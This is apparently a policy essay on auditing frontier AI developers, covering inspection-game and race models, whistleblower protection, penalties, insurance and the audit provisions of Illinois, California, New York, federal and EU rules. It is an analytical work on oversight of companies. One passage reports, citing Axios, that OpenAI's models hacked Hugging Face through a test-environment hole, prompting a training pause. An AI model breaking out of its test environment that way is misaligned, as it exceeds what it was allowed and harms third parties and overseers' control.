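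*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that timing also matters when an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover. Suppose an auditor has one surprise visit a year, and the company would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from a successful breach. By von Stengel's formula, the auditor should have a 20% chance of visiting in each of the first three quarters and a 40% chance of visiting in the last. If the auditor commits to this schedule, the company complies until the visit and can then commit breaches undetected for the rest of the year. The inspector in this model detects only violations that happen during a visit, but an auditor of AI developers can do better by checking last year's records in next year's audit. It also helps if the company can't tell when the year's last visit has happened.

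### Whistleblowers

A company can hide a document from an auditor more easily than it can hide a decision from the employees who carried it out. Suppose ten employees know that the company skipped a test, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If the auditor alone would detect the breach half the time, adding the employees' reports raises the chance of detection to about 70% and lowers the penalty needed to deter the $50 million breach from $200 million to about $143 million.

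In reality the employees watch one another. If the company fires the first person who speaks up, each of the others' chance of speaking up might fall to 1%, and the required penalty would rise again to about $183 million. Protecting one whistleblower therefore also affects whether others speak up.

California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers fairly strong protection, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the California Legislature's analysis, contractors were dropped from the bill while it was under discussion. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

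If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

California's SB 53 lists the people to whom a covered employee can safely report, and outside auditors are not on the list. A researcher who tells METR that a colleague cut a test short may have less protection under the law than one who tells the attorney general. Illinois has a similar list, but it also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith, without specifying to whom, which could cover telling an auditor. New York's RAISE Act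 has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there must rely on other laws.

The EU's general protection against retaliation has applied to reports under the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The Commission aims to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, which may be too slow for an employee who knows about a release planned for next week.

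### Norms and staff opinion

Developers care about more than expected penalties. Anthropic disclosed its own lapses in 2024, before any of these laws' obligations applied, and OpenAI fixed the flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Many employees at these companies took their jobs because they worry about the risks, and they can leave. If managers expect a breach to drive away researchers worth $30 million to the company, the $50 million gain from the breach shrinks to $20 million, and a penalty of $80 million is enough to deter it.

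This is a good reason not to treat the deterrence condition as a prediction. A company may keep its word even when, by that calculation, it would gain from cheating. But staff can only object to what they know about. If ten people know about a skipped test and a thousand don't, most of the staff will learn about it from a published audit or not at all. Staff opinion therefore makes audits more useful, provided the audits are published.

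Norms have also been least reliable for the most demanding promises. Fixing a flaw in a day is a small burden, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. The best counterexample is Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026, which no law required. But it is only one case, and a six-week delay is a much smaller commitment than an open-ended pause.

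A small fine might even weaken a norm. Managers who would be ashamed to break a promise may feel less ashamed if they can treat a $1 million fine as a fee for breaking it. But breaking the law looks worse to employees, customers and investors than breaking a voluntary policy, so a small fine could deter more than its size suggests. Which effect is stronger will probably depend on whether the public hears about the violation.

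### False findings and candour

Auditors can also accuse a company that did nothing wrong. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) takes account of both possible errors, the false alarm and the missed violation. If *f* is the chance of a false finding against a company that complied, complying no longer protects it completely, and the deterrence condition becomes

*a* × (*d* − *f*) × *e* × *F* ≥ *g*.

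With a 10% chance of a false finding, the penalty needed in the original example rises from $200 million to $250 million, and a company that kept every promise would still lose $12.5 million on average. If false findings were as common as correct ones, no penalty would deter companies from breaking their promises. Heavy penalties therefore require better evidence and a chance for the company to reply. The EU must show a company its preliminary findings before fining it, and the Court of Justice can cancel the fine. The state laws exempt false statements that a company made in good faith and with good reason.

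Harsh penalties can also make breaches harder to find. Suppose a legislature doubles the penalty from $200 million to $400 million, and the company's lawyers then tell staff to discuss test results only by phone. If the auditor's chance of detecting a breach falls from 50% to 20%, the expected penalty falls from $100 million to $80 million. A company can also protect itself by promising less. Gallagher complains that Anthropic's legally binding framework is vaguer than its voluntary one, which suggests that this may happen even with penalties of $1 million.

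A lower penalty for companies that report their own breaches would help, but it has to be set at the right level. In the original example, a company that hides a breach expects to pay $50 million, so it will report the breach only if the penalty for doing so is lower. But with a penalty that low, a company can break the commitment on purpose, report the breach, and still profit. Doubling the penalty for hidden breaches to $400 million solves this, as long as the auditor remains as likely to detect them. A company that hides a breach then expects to pay $100 million, so a $75 million penalty for reported breaches, for example, would make reporting cheaper than hiding and still leave the company worse off than if it had complied.

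A company that reports an honest mistake should get a much larger discount on its penalty, because it gained little from the mistake. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company only for intentional or negligent conduct. The three state laws adjust the penalty to the severity of the violation, but their penalty clauses include no discount for self-reporting. A developer that finds it ran its tests three days late, as Anthropic did, now has to consult its lawyers before disclosing the mistake.

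## Why competition makes audits unattractive

Penalties can't deter a developer that nobody audits, and most audits of AI developers so far have been voluntary. According to a common argument, competition will keep them rare and shallow. A deep audit takes time and requires a developer to give up secrecy and some freedom to act, while much of the benefit goes to others, including its rivals. Being first to a new capability is very valuable, and no developer can confirm that its rivals accept the same burdens. Each developer therefore prefers a shallow audit or none, even if all of them would be better off with deep ones.

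Most of this is right, but the cost that comes to mind first, the auditor's fee, hardly matters.

### What an audit costs the developer

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, at $2 per chip per hour. The run costs $432 million, or $1 million every five hours. An audit at the second of the four assurance levels starts at roughly $1 million, so a company that can afford the run isn't going to refuse the audit to save the fee.

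Delay is much more expensive. If the new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day and an audit holds up its release for three weeks, the developer loses $105 million in revenue. Not every audit has to hold up a release, though. Auditors can examine security or governance between releases, and METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports when the models were already in use. But an audit that finishes after a release can't prevent it.

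An audited developer also runs the risk that its trade secrets will leak, and its unaudited rivals don't.

The findings may be the most expensive part of an audit. Before an audit, managers can release a borderline model sincerely believing it is safe enough. Once an auditor has told them in writing that a safeguard fails, they have to fix it or release the model anyway and hope the report never comes out in court. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), count the revenue from products a company decides not to build among the costs of acting responsibly, and an audit makes that decision harder to avoid.

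Audits can also save a developer money. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit may catch a problem before it becomes an expensive incident, and may later help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause model training after its models hacked Hugging Face. If an auditor had found the hole in the test environment beforehand, OpenAI might have avoided that pause.

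### Who benefits, and what a lead is worth

Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers, unless the law makes them pay for that harm. But the law can't make a company pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion caused a disaster costing $5 trillion, at least nine-tenths of the loss would fall on others.

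An audit that prevents an AI disaster also protects the developer's competitors, who paid nothing for it, because distrust after a disaster can spread to other companies. This happened after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, and Brundage and colleagues warn that such distrust can last for years. The audited developer, meanwhile, is still exposed to a disaster at a company that refused to be audited.

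The value of being first is harder to establish. An early leader can keep customers who find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce chips and researchers. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market later often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, developers have much less reason to race.

The case for a large first-mover advantage has become stronger. If a company's best model helps it build the next one, a small lead can grow. METR's October estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes this more plausible, though it doesn't show that rivals can't keep up.

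Companies that are behind may be the most tempted to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. This is only suggestive, because the participants were volunteers rather than companies with boards and lawyers. The result fits the Future of Life Institute's July grades, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best, but trailing companies may also have less money to spend on safety.

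### How insiders describe the race

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that companies can't do this alone because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The argument that competition discourages audits is similar.

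Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the letter with comments from signatories. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure by default rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

The letter's signatories know the business, and some of them make the decisions they are worried about. But the letter doesn't show what staff in general think, since a tally that Mowshowitz quotes puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Blaming competition is also convenient for a company that would rather not defend its own choices. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left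 Anthropic in September, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

The letter is also about slowing down, which is a far greater burden on a developer than an audit. A developer that can't pause alone may well be able to undergo an audit alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. The letter is therefore good evidence that developers can't check on one another, but only weak evidence that they find audits too burdensome.

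### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. If both accept deep audits, or both refuse, they split it equally. If only one refuses, it moves faster and takes 60. Each unaudited developer also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and this added risk lowers each developer's result by 8. The table gives developer A's result and then developer B's.

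| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 50, 50 | 32, 52 |
| A refuses | 52, 32 | 34, 34 |

If B accepts, A gets 52 by refusing and 50 by accepting. If B refuses, A gets 34 by refusing and 32 by accepting. A is better off refusing either way, and so is B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both refuse and get 34 each, although they would get 50 each if both accepted.

A developer that refuses an audit wins another 10 of the prize and loses 8 to the added risk of an accident, for a net gain of 2. Its rival loses 18, but the developer has no reason to care about that.

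A private reward of more than 2 for being audited leads developers to accept audits instead of refusing them. With a reward of 3, a developer gets 53 by accepting and 52 by refusing if its rival accepts, and 35 by accepting and 34 by refusing if its rival refuses. Both developers therefore accept, whatever they expect the other to do.

The required reward is small only because refusing brings a small advantage in this example. If a lone refuser took 70, the reward would have to exceed 12. If a lone refuser took 57, both developers would accept without any reward, because each would gain 7 but lose 8 by refusing. Much of the disagreement about whether competition rules out voluntary audits is about how much a developer would gain and lose by refusing, and nobody has measured either amount.

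If developers choose only once whether to accept an audit, being able to check on a rival makes no difference, because a developer that knew for certain its rival had accepted would still refuse. Checking matters when the same companies face this choice repeatedly.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose the two developers face this choice with every new generation of models. Each accepts audits until it sees the other refuse, and refuses from then on. A developer that refuses gains 2 now but loses 16 in every later round. A developer will therefore keep accepting as long as it values each round at least one-ninth as much as the round before, which most companies would.

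That assumes each developer sees at once what the other has done. In practice, a developer can announce an audit and then keep the auditor away from anything important. If its rival has only a 10% chance of noticing in each round, the developer will cheat unless it values each round at least five-ninths as much as the round before. It will also cheat if it expects this round to decide the race for good. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once.

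They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and all five have a place in the game.

| Condition | In the game | What might improve it for audits |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The chance that the rival accepts | Evidence that the rival's audit was a real one |
| Shared upside | 50 each if both accept | Customers who buy more from an industry they trust |
| Low exposure | 32 for accepting alone | Quicker audits that protect secrets better |
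| Low advantage | 52 for refusing alone | Contracts that exclude unaudited developers |
| Shared downside | 34 each if both refuse | A better understanding of what an accident would cost everyone |

In the original one-off game, refusing is better by 2 however likely the rival is to accept, so trust can't solve the problem. Trust becomes useful when joint audits bring a benefit that neither developer could get alone. Suppose customers buy more AI once both developers are audited, which raises each developer's result from 50 to 56. A developer then does better by accepting if its rival accepts, but still does better by refusing if its rival refuses. It should accept if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of accepting.

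Askell and colleagues admit that real companies can invest a little more or a little less in safety, rather than simply cooperating or refusing, and that they may cut corners without realising it. Audits also vary in depth, so a developer under pressure will probably choose a shallow audit over refusing one. It can then tell the public that it has been audited while giving up much less than a rigorous audit would require.

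### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

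A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it also adds ε to the chance of a disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so it loses ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

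*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if that is more than 1.

With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ at 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ still at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
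|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Without any knowledge of capabilities, a team can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

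Publishing an audit's finding that a developer is only slightly ahead could push both the developer and its rivals to hurry. A finding that a developer's safeguards are good should have the opposite effect, but this can't appear in the model, because its teams have no way to promise a safety level and prove they kept to it. Auditors could publish what they learn about safeguards and keep capability figures confidential, as far as the two can be separated.

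The model's percentages aren't forecasts. It assumes that the race has one finish line, that teams can always make their AI completely safe by giving up some speed, and that nobody gets caught or fined for neglecting safety.

Two recent papers drop some of these assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause as long as their AI isn't too far ahead of safety research, and race once it is. Developers would then find it hardest to stop when they most needed to, which is a good reason to set up audits early.

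*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the audits in the White House accord. In the model, audits can reduce risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety, but they need not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Removing the contest itself closes more than 90% of the model's gap in catastrophic risk between racing and coordinating.

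### Auditors have incentives too

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds auditors to a model of the race between AI developers. In the model, the government requires every developer to use a private regulator, which acts as its auditor. A thorough auditor spends one unit more than a careless one and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while a careless auditor catches none. Developers see which kind of auditor they face and then decide whether to cut corners on safety. Over time, developers and auditors copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

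In the main example in Bova and colleagues' paper, cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. A developer caught by an auditor has to slow down to half the speed of a safe developer. The paper's formulas imply that, without an auditor, developers would cut corners unless the risk was above about 78%, although society would want them to be careful at any risk above 33%. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "dilemma zone".

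In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails to motivate them to be thorough. Developers behave well when they face a thorough auditor, so that auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and takes a net loss of 1. As a result, auditors learn to be careless and developers learn to cut corners.

The alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if the auditor fails to catch an unsafe developer. When developers behave well only under a thorough auditor, that auditor keeps the payment and nets 0.2, while a careless auditor loses it and nets nothing. Many auditors become thorough, though some still become careless once developers have behaved well for a while.

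Gujarat's accuracy pay worked on a similar principle. In both cases, somebody has to find out what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues accept that a government would need to do this by monitoring developers itself.

The model has 50 developers and 50 auditors who learn from their peers, while the real industry has only a handful of each. It also leaves out developers shopping for lenient auditors, which Bova and colleagues expect to happen if the market sets the price of an audit.

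Bova and colleagues' results also depend heavily on whose losses count. If cutting corners made developers four times as fast, their basic model would favour caution only if the risk of disaster exceeded 75%. That threshold seems absurdly high for a serious disaster, and it is so high because the basic model counts only harm to the developer. When they add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefits of having the technology sooner, the case for auditing becomes much stronger.

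### Who might reward an audited developer

In the two-developer game, the reward has to exceed 2% of the prize. If the prize is a market worth $40 billion a year, the reward has to be more than $800 million a year for each developer. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss how the market could encourage audits through insurance, procurement and investor pressure.

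Customers are the most promising source of demand for audits. A careless developer can currently make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would let buyers tell them apart. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage suggests that a bank that runs important processes on a model might insist on an audit before signing a contract.

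Customers want to know whether the product works for them, so they have little reason to pay for an audit of an unreleased model, or of the risk that someone else will use the product to build a weapon. Most of them also can't judge how deep an audit was. If developers can win the same contracts with a shallow audit as with a deep one, they will buy the shallow one. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have few customers to please because selling products isn't their priority.

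Brundage expects insurers to be especially important, and told Fortune that "insurance moves fast". The AI Underwriting Company, which helps fund his think tank, AVERI, has proposed an underwriting standard for AI and would benefit if he is right. Discounts on premiums seem too small to persuade a frontier developer to be audited. If a developer pays $20 million a year for $500 million of cover and its insurer offers a 25% discount for an audit, the developer saves $5 million, which would make up for one day's delay in the earlier example. An insurer that refused to cover unaudited developers would have more influence, but only over developers that need the cover.

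The largest risks may be beyond private insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that they could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but that much larger ones are nearly uninsurable. It also expects insurers to struggle with criminal misuse, as they have in cybersecurity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more optimistic about catastrophes, because companies' own incentives are most distorted there and insurers have the most to correct. But its proposal for AI depends on a legal mandate to buy insurance, which would lead developers to form a mutual insurer or a similar pool. Developers would then at least have a reason to care about one another's audits, because they would be insuring one another.

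Investors could favor or oppose audits. Someone who owns shares in both developers in the game gets 100 if both accept audits, 84 if one refuses and 68 if both refuse, so a diversified investor should want every developer audited. An investor in only one of them wants that company to refuse. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Many investors therefore have a lot to lose from an accident, but also from any news that slows the industry.

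Governments are large customers, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. A government can also use its spending to discourage caution. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, in February 2026 the US Department of War blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI made a deal with the department the same week. The dispute was not about audits, but a developer could reasonably conclude from it that its restraint might win business for a rival.

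The market therefore does reward audits, but mostly audits of products, and often shallow ones. Anthropic doesn't fit this argument easily, because it gave METR employee-like access that no law or customer is known to have required. It may expect a reputation for safety to attract staff and customers, or it may care about more than beating its competitors. Askell and colleagues also allow for such motives, and treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case. But one developer's willingness to be audited doesn't help much if others can take its customers while it waits for its auditors.

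### Why governments hesitate too

A government could reward developers for accepting audits, or punish them for refusing, but governments are also competing with each other. Axios reports that in September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause for the same reason as Vance, "because the Chinese won't pause".

The need to stay ahead of China is a better argument against a pause than against an audit. If America is several months ahead, a three-week audit doesn't give up the lead. Delays could add up if each model helps to build the next, since a three-week delay on each of four releases a year would total twelve weeks. But auditors can do much of their work during training, and if audits lead to better security, they would make it harder for China to steal American models.

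The American government has also been willing to delay releases when it saw a reason to. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those delays were as long as the ones many audits would cause. Fear of China evidently doesn't rule out every delay, so it can't be the only obstacle to audits.

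A shortage of expertise is another obstacle. A government that can't judge an audit has good reason to worry about requiring one, because it may enforce rules that are far too strict or too lax. IFP thinks American policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. It also doesn't want any new policy to systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, which is hard to avoid without experts who can tell which companies are cautious.

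The benefits of a successful audit are also invisible, because voters notice a delayed product or a company that moves abroad but not a disaster that was prevented. Brundage and colleagues note that in many industries strict oversight came only after people had died. In 1937 a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and new drugs then had to be approved before sale. American aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying couldn't reach its commercial potential until it was safer, though standards rose sharply only after later crashes.

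A federal bill known as GAAIA would go further than any of the state laws. It would require developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe were adequate and whether it followed its own framework. Transformer covered the bill under the title *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Some of the resistance to audits comes from developers. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of calling for safety in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios also reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

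If Bores is right, competition alone doesn't easily explain this lobbying. A developer that avoids audits only because its rivals would get ahead should welcome a rule that applies to every developer. One that opposes such a rule might dislike disclosure and unwelcome findings whatever its rivals do. It might also reasonably object to a badly drafted bill or to different audit rules in every state.

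## Whether a shared requirement removes the competitive penalty

If every developer has to accept an audit, none falls behind by accepting one. In the two-developer game, each developer got 34 when both refused audits and 50 when both accepted, but neither would accept alone. A law that requires both to accept gives each of them 50. It can therefore be sensible for a developer to avoid a voluntary audit while supporting a law that requires one, and doing both isn't necessarily hypocritical.

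A shared rule keeps a developer from falling behind rivals that release without waiting for an audit, but it doesn't remove the audit's expense or delay. Every developer still pays its auditor, and if an audit holds up each release by three weeks, customers wait three weeks longer for each new model.

### What has to be the same for everyone

A shared audit requirement removes the competitive disadvantage only if it covers every serious competitor, demands audits of the same depth, carries a credible penalty for violations, and leaves developers no easy way to escape to another jurisdiction.

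An audit law that exempts one developer can still leave the others better off if accidents do enough harm. In the original game, a developer that refused an audit beat an audited rival by 60 to 40. Suppose three developers compete on the same terms, and the law covers only two of them. The exempt developer takes about 43 of the prize and the other two about 29 each, instead of 33 each. But each unaudited developer also adds an accident risk that lowers everyone's payoff by 8, and the law removes this risk for two of the three. The covered developers end up with about 21 each, compared with about 9 if nobody is audited. If each unaudited developer lowered everyone's payoff by less than about 2.4, the law would leave the covered developers worse off.

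Two companies can both pass an audit but bear very different burdens if the audits differ in depth. If one company's audit delays a release by three weeks and its rival's by one, the rival gains 14 days, worth $70 million at $5 million a day in extra sales. Both companies therefore have a reason to look for the quicker auditor.

The penalty for refusing an audit has to exceed what a company gains by refusing. Under the game's assumptions, that gain would be $800 million in a market worth $40 billion a year. Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation is far less than that, at $1 million.

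Whether a developer can avoid a state's audit requirement by leaving depends on how much business it would lose. Illinois accounts for roughly 4% of the American economy, so a developer with $10 billion in American sales, spread evenly across the economy, would lose about $400 million a year by leaving the state. That is far more than an auditor's fee, but only half of the $800 million it could gain by avoiding the audit. If California and New York required the same audit, the developer would have to leave all three states, which make up about a quarter of the economy, and would lose roughly $2.5 billion a year. Under a federal law, it would have to give up all $10 billion.

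### What the laws require

Only one of the laws in the table requires a developer to hire an auditor. Most of the others either require disclosure or help an auditing profession develop.

| Measure and status | Who is covered | What is audited | Criterion | Auditor and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance and internal controls, every year | The law and the developer's own framework | Private auditor hired by the developer, with all materials "reasonably necessary" |
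| California SB 53, in force | The same thresholds as Illinois | No audit required | The developer's own framework | None, but developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Auditors, not developers | No audit required | Standards still to be written | Only registered auditors may offer AI audits |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in Illinois, with computing costs above $100 million | No audit required | The developer's own framework | None |
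| Virginia HB 797, enacted 2026 | Nobody yet | No audit required | None yet | A commission is studying how to license auditors |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Developers that sign, for their riskiest models | The models, with exemptions | The code and the developer's own framework | Outside evaluators with "appropriate" access |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, proposed | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with duties that depend on size | The largest developers | A single national standard | Independent third party |
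| California ASSURE Act, proposed December 2026 | Strictest duties for developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research | The developer, from inside | New safety requirements as well as disclosure | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |

Illinois has gone furthest, enacting SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state did so despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws of this kind. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

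The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires several features of a good audit. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The report must describe each material departure from the rules and the reason for it, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain the auditor's methods, and include the lead auditor's signature.

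The audit requirement's weaknesses are mostly in what the auditor checks. The Act limits the audit to a single section, which covers the developer's framework, its public reports and the accuracy of its statements, although Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them. The developer also writes the framework it must follow and sets the thresholds for dangerous abilities, so an auditor can report that the company kept its rules without saying whether the rules were any good.

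The access clause entitles the auditor to "materials", including unredacted versions of published documents. It doesn't mention testing models or interviewing staff, although an auditor could argue that both are necessary. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer also removes trade secrets and other sensitive material from the report before sending it to the attorney general, the only official who can sue over a violation. The Act doesn't guarantee the attorney general an unredacted copy.

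California has so far regulated the auditors instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for auditors (Transparency Coalition). AB 1405 sets up a registry and bars anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. The registry must be fully working by January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*), a year after Illinois starts requiring audits.

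Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislators asked a commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and Transparency Coalition expects the legislature to consider a bill in early 2027.

Developers that sign Europe's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce. Meta declined to sign when the code came out. It still had to follow the AI Act, which binds every provider that puts a model on the European market, but providers that don't sign the code must show in other ways that they comply.

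### The federal bills and the ASSURE Act

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the shared rule the argument requires, because it would apply throughout the United States. It would cover any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Its sponsors want one national standard for audits and reporting in place of different state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

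In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action on the bill since its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), an earlier draft from the same sponsors, was more specific about auditors. The head of the Commerce Department's AI centre would license them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). They would audit each large developer twice a year and whenever the head of the centre asked, and would send their reports to the centre. They would also judge the developer's framework itself, so a company couldn't make its audit easier by promising less, as it can in Illinois.

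The draft would also block state laws on developing AI models for three years. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody has formally introduced the draft, but it could conflict with parts of a new California bill if Congress adopted it as written.

That bill is the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. Her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes a much more demanding system than SB 53. Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers, which would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Newsweek reports that a state office could order a company to suspend a model's training,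 use or release.

A second bill introduced the same day, SB 27, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among research, reducing risks and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify the figures. The state could also limit how much computing power a company uses for frontier research.

### How the laws measure up

The three enacted state laws cover nearly the same companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws follow a common template, which would make it fairly easy for California and New York to add an audit like Illinois's. For now, a developer covered in all three states and its covered rivals each need only one audit.

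The revenue threshold leaves the biggest gap in coverage. A well-funded developer with almost no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a model using well over 10²⁶ operations without Illinois requiring an audit. The ASSURE Act would close most of this gap by counting research spending instead of sales. Illinois's definition of a "person" also leaves out government bodies, so a national laboratory that trained its own frontier model would be exempt.

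The Illinois Act falls furthest short on depth. Suppose one company's framework requires tests before internal use and another's requires them only before release. Auditors could do equally good work at both companies, but the first would bear a greater burden because it promised more. It could remove the difference by weakening its framework. The Act would require it to publish a justification within 30 days, but doesn't require the justification to be good.

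Enforcement looks weak because the fine for skipping an audit may be no larger than the auditor's bill. The law may still work better than the fine suggests, since a missing report would be easy to spot and few well-known companies would want to explain to customers why they had openly ignored the law. That embarrassment would deter companies from skipping an audit much more than from getting a shallow one.

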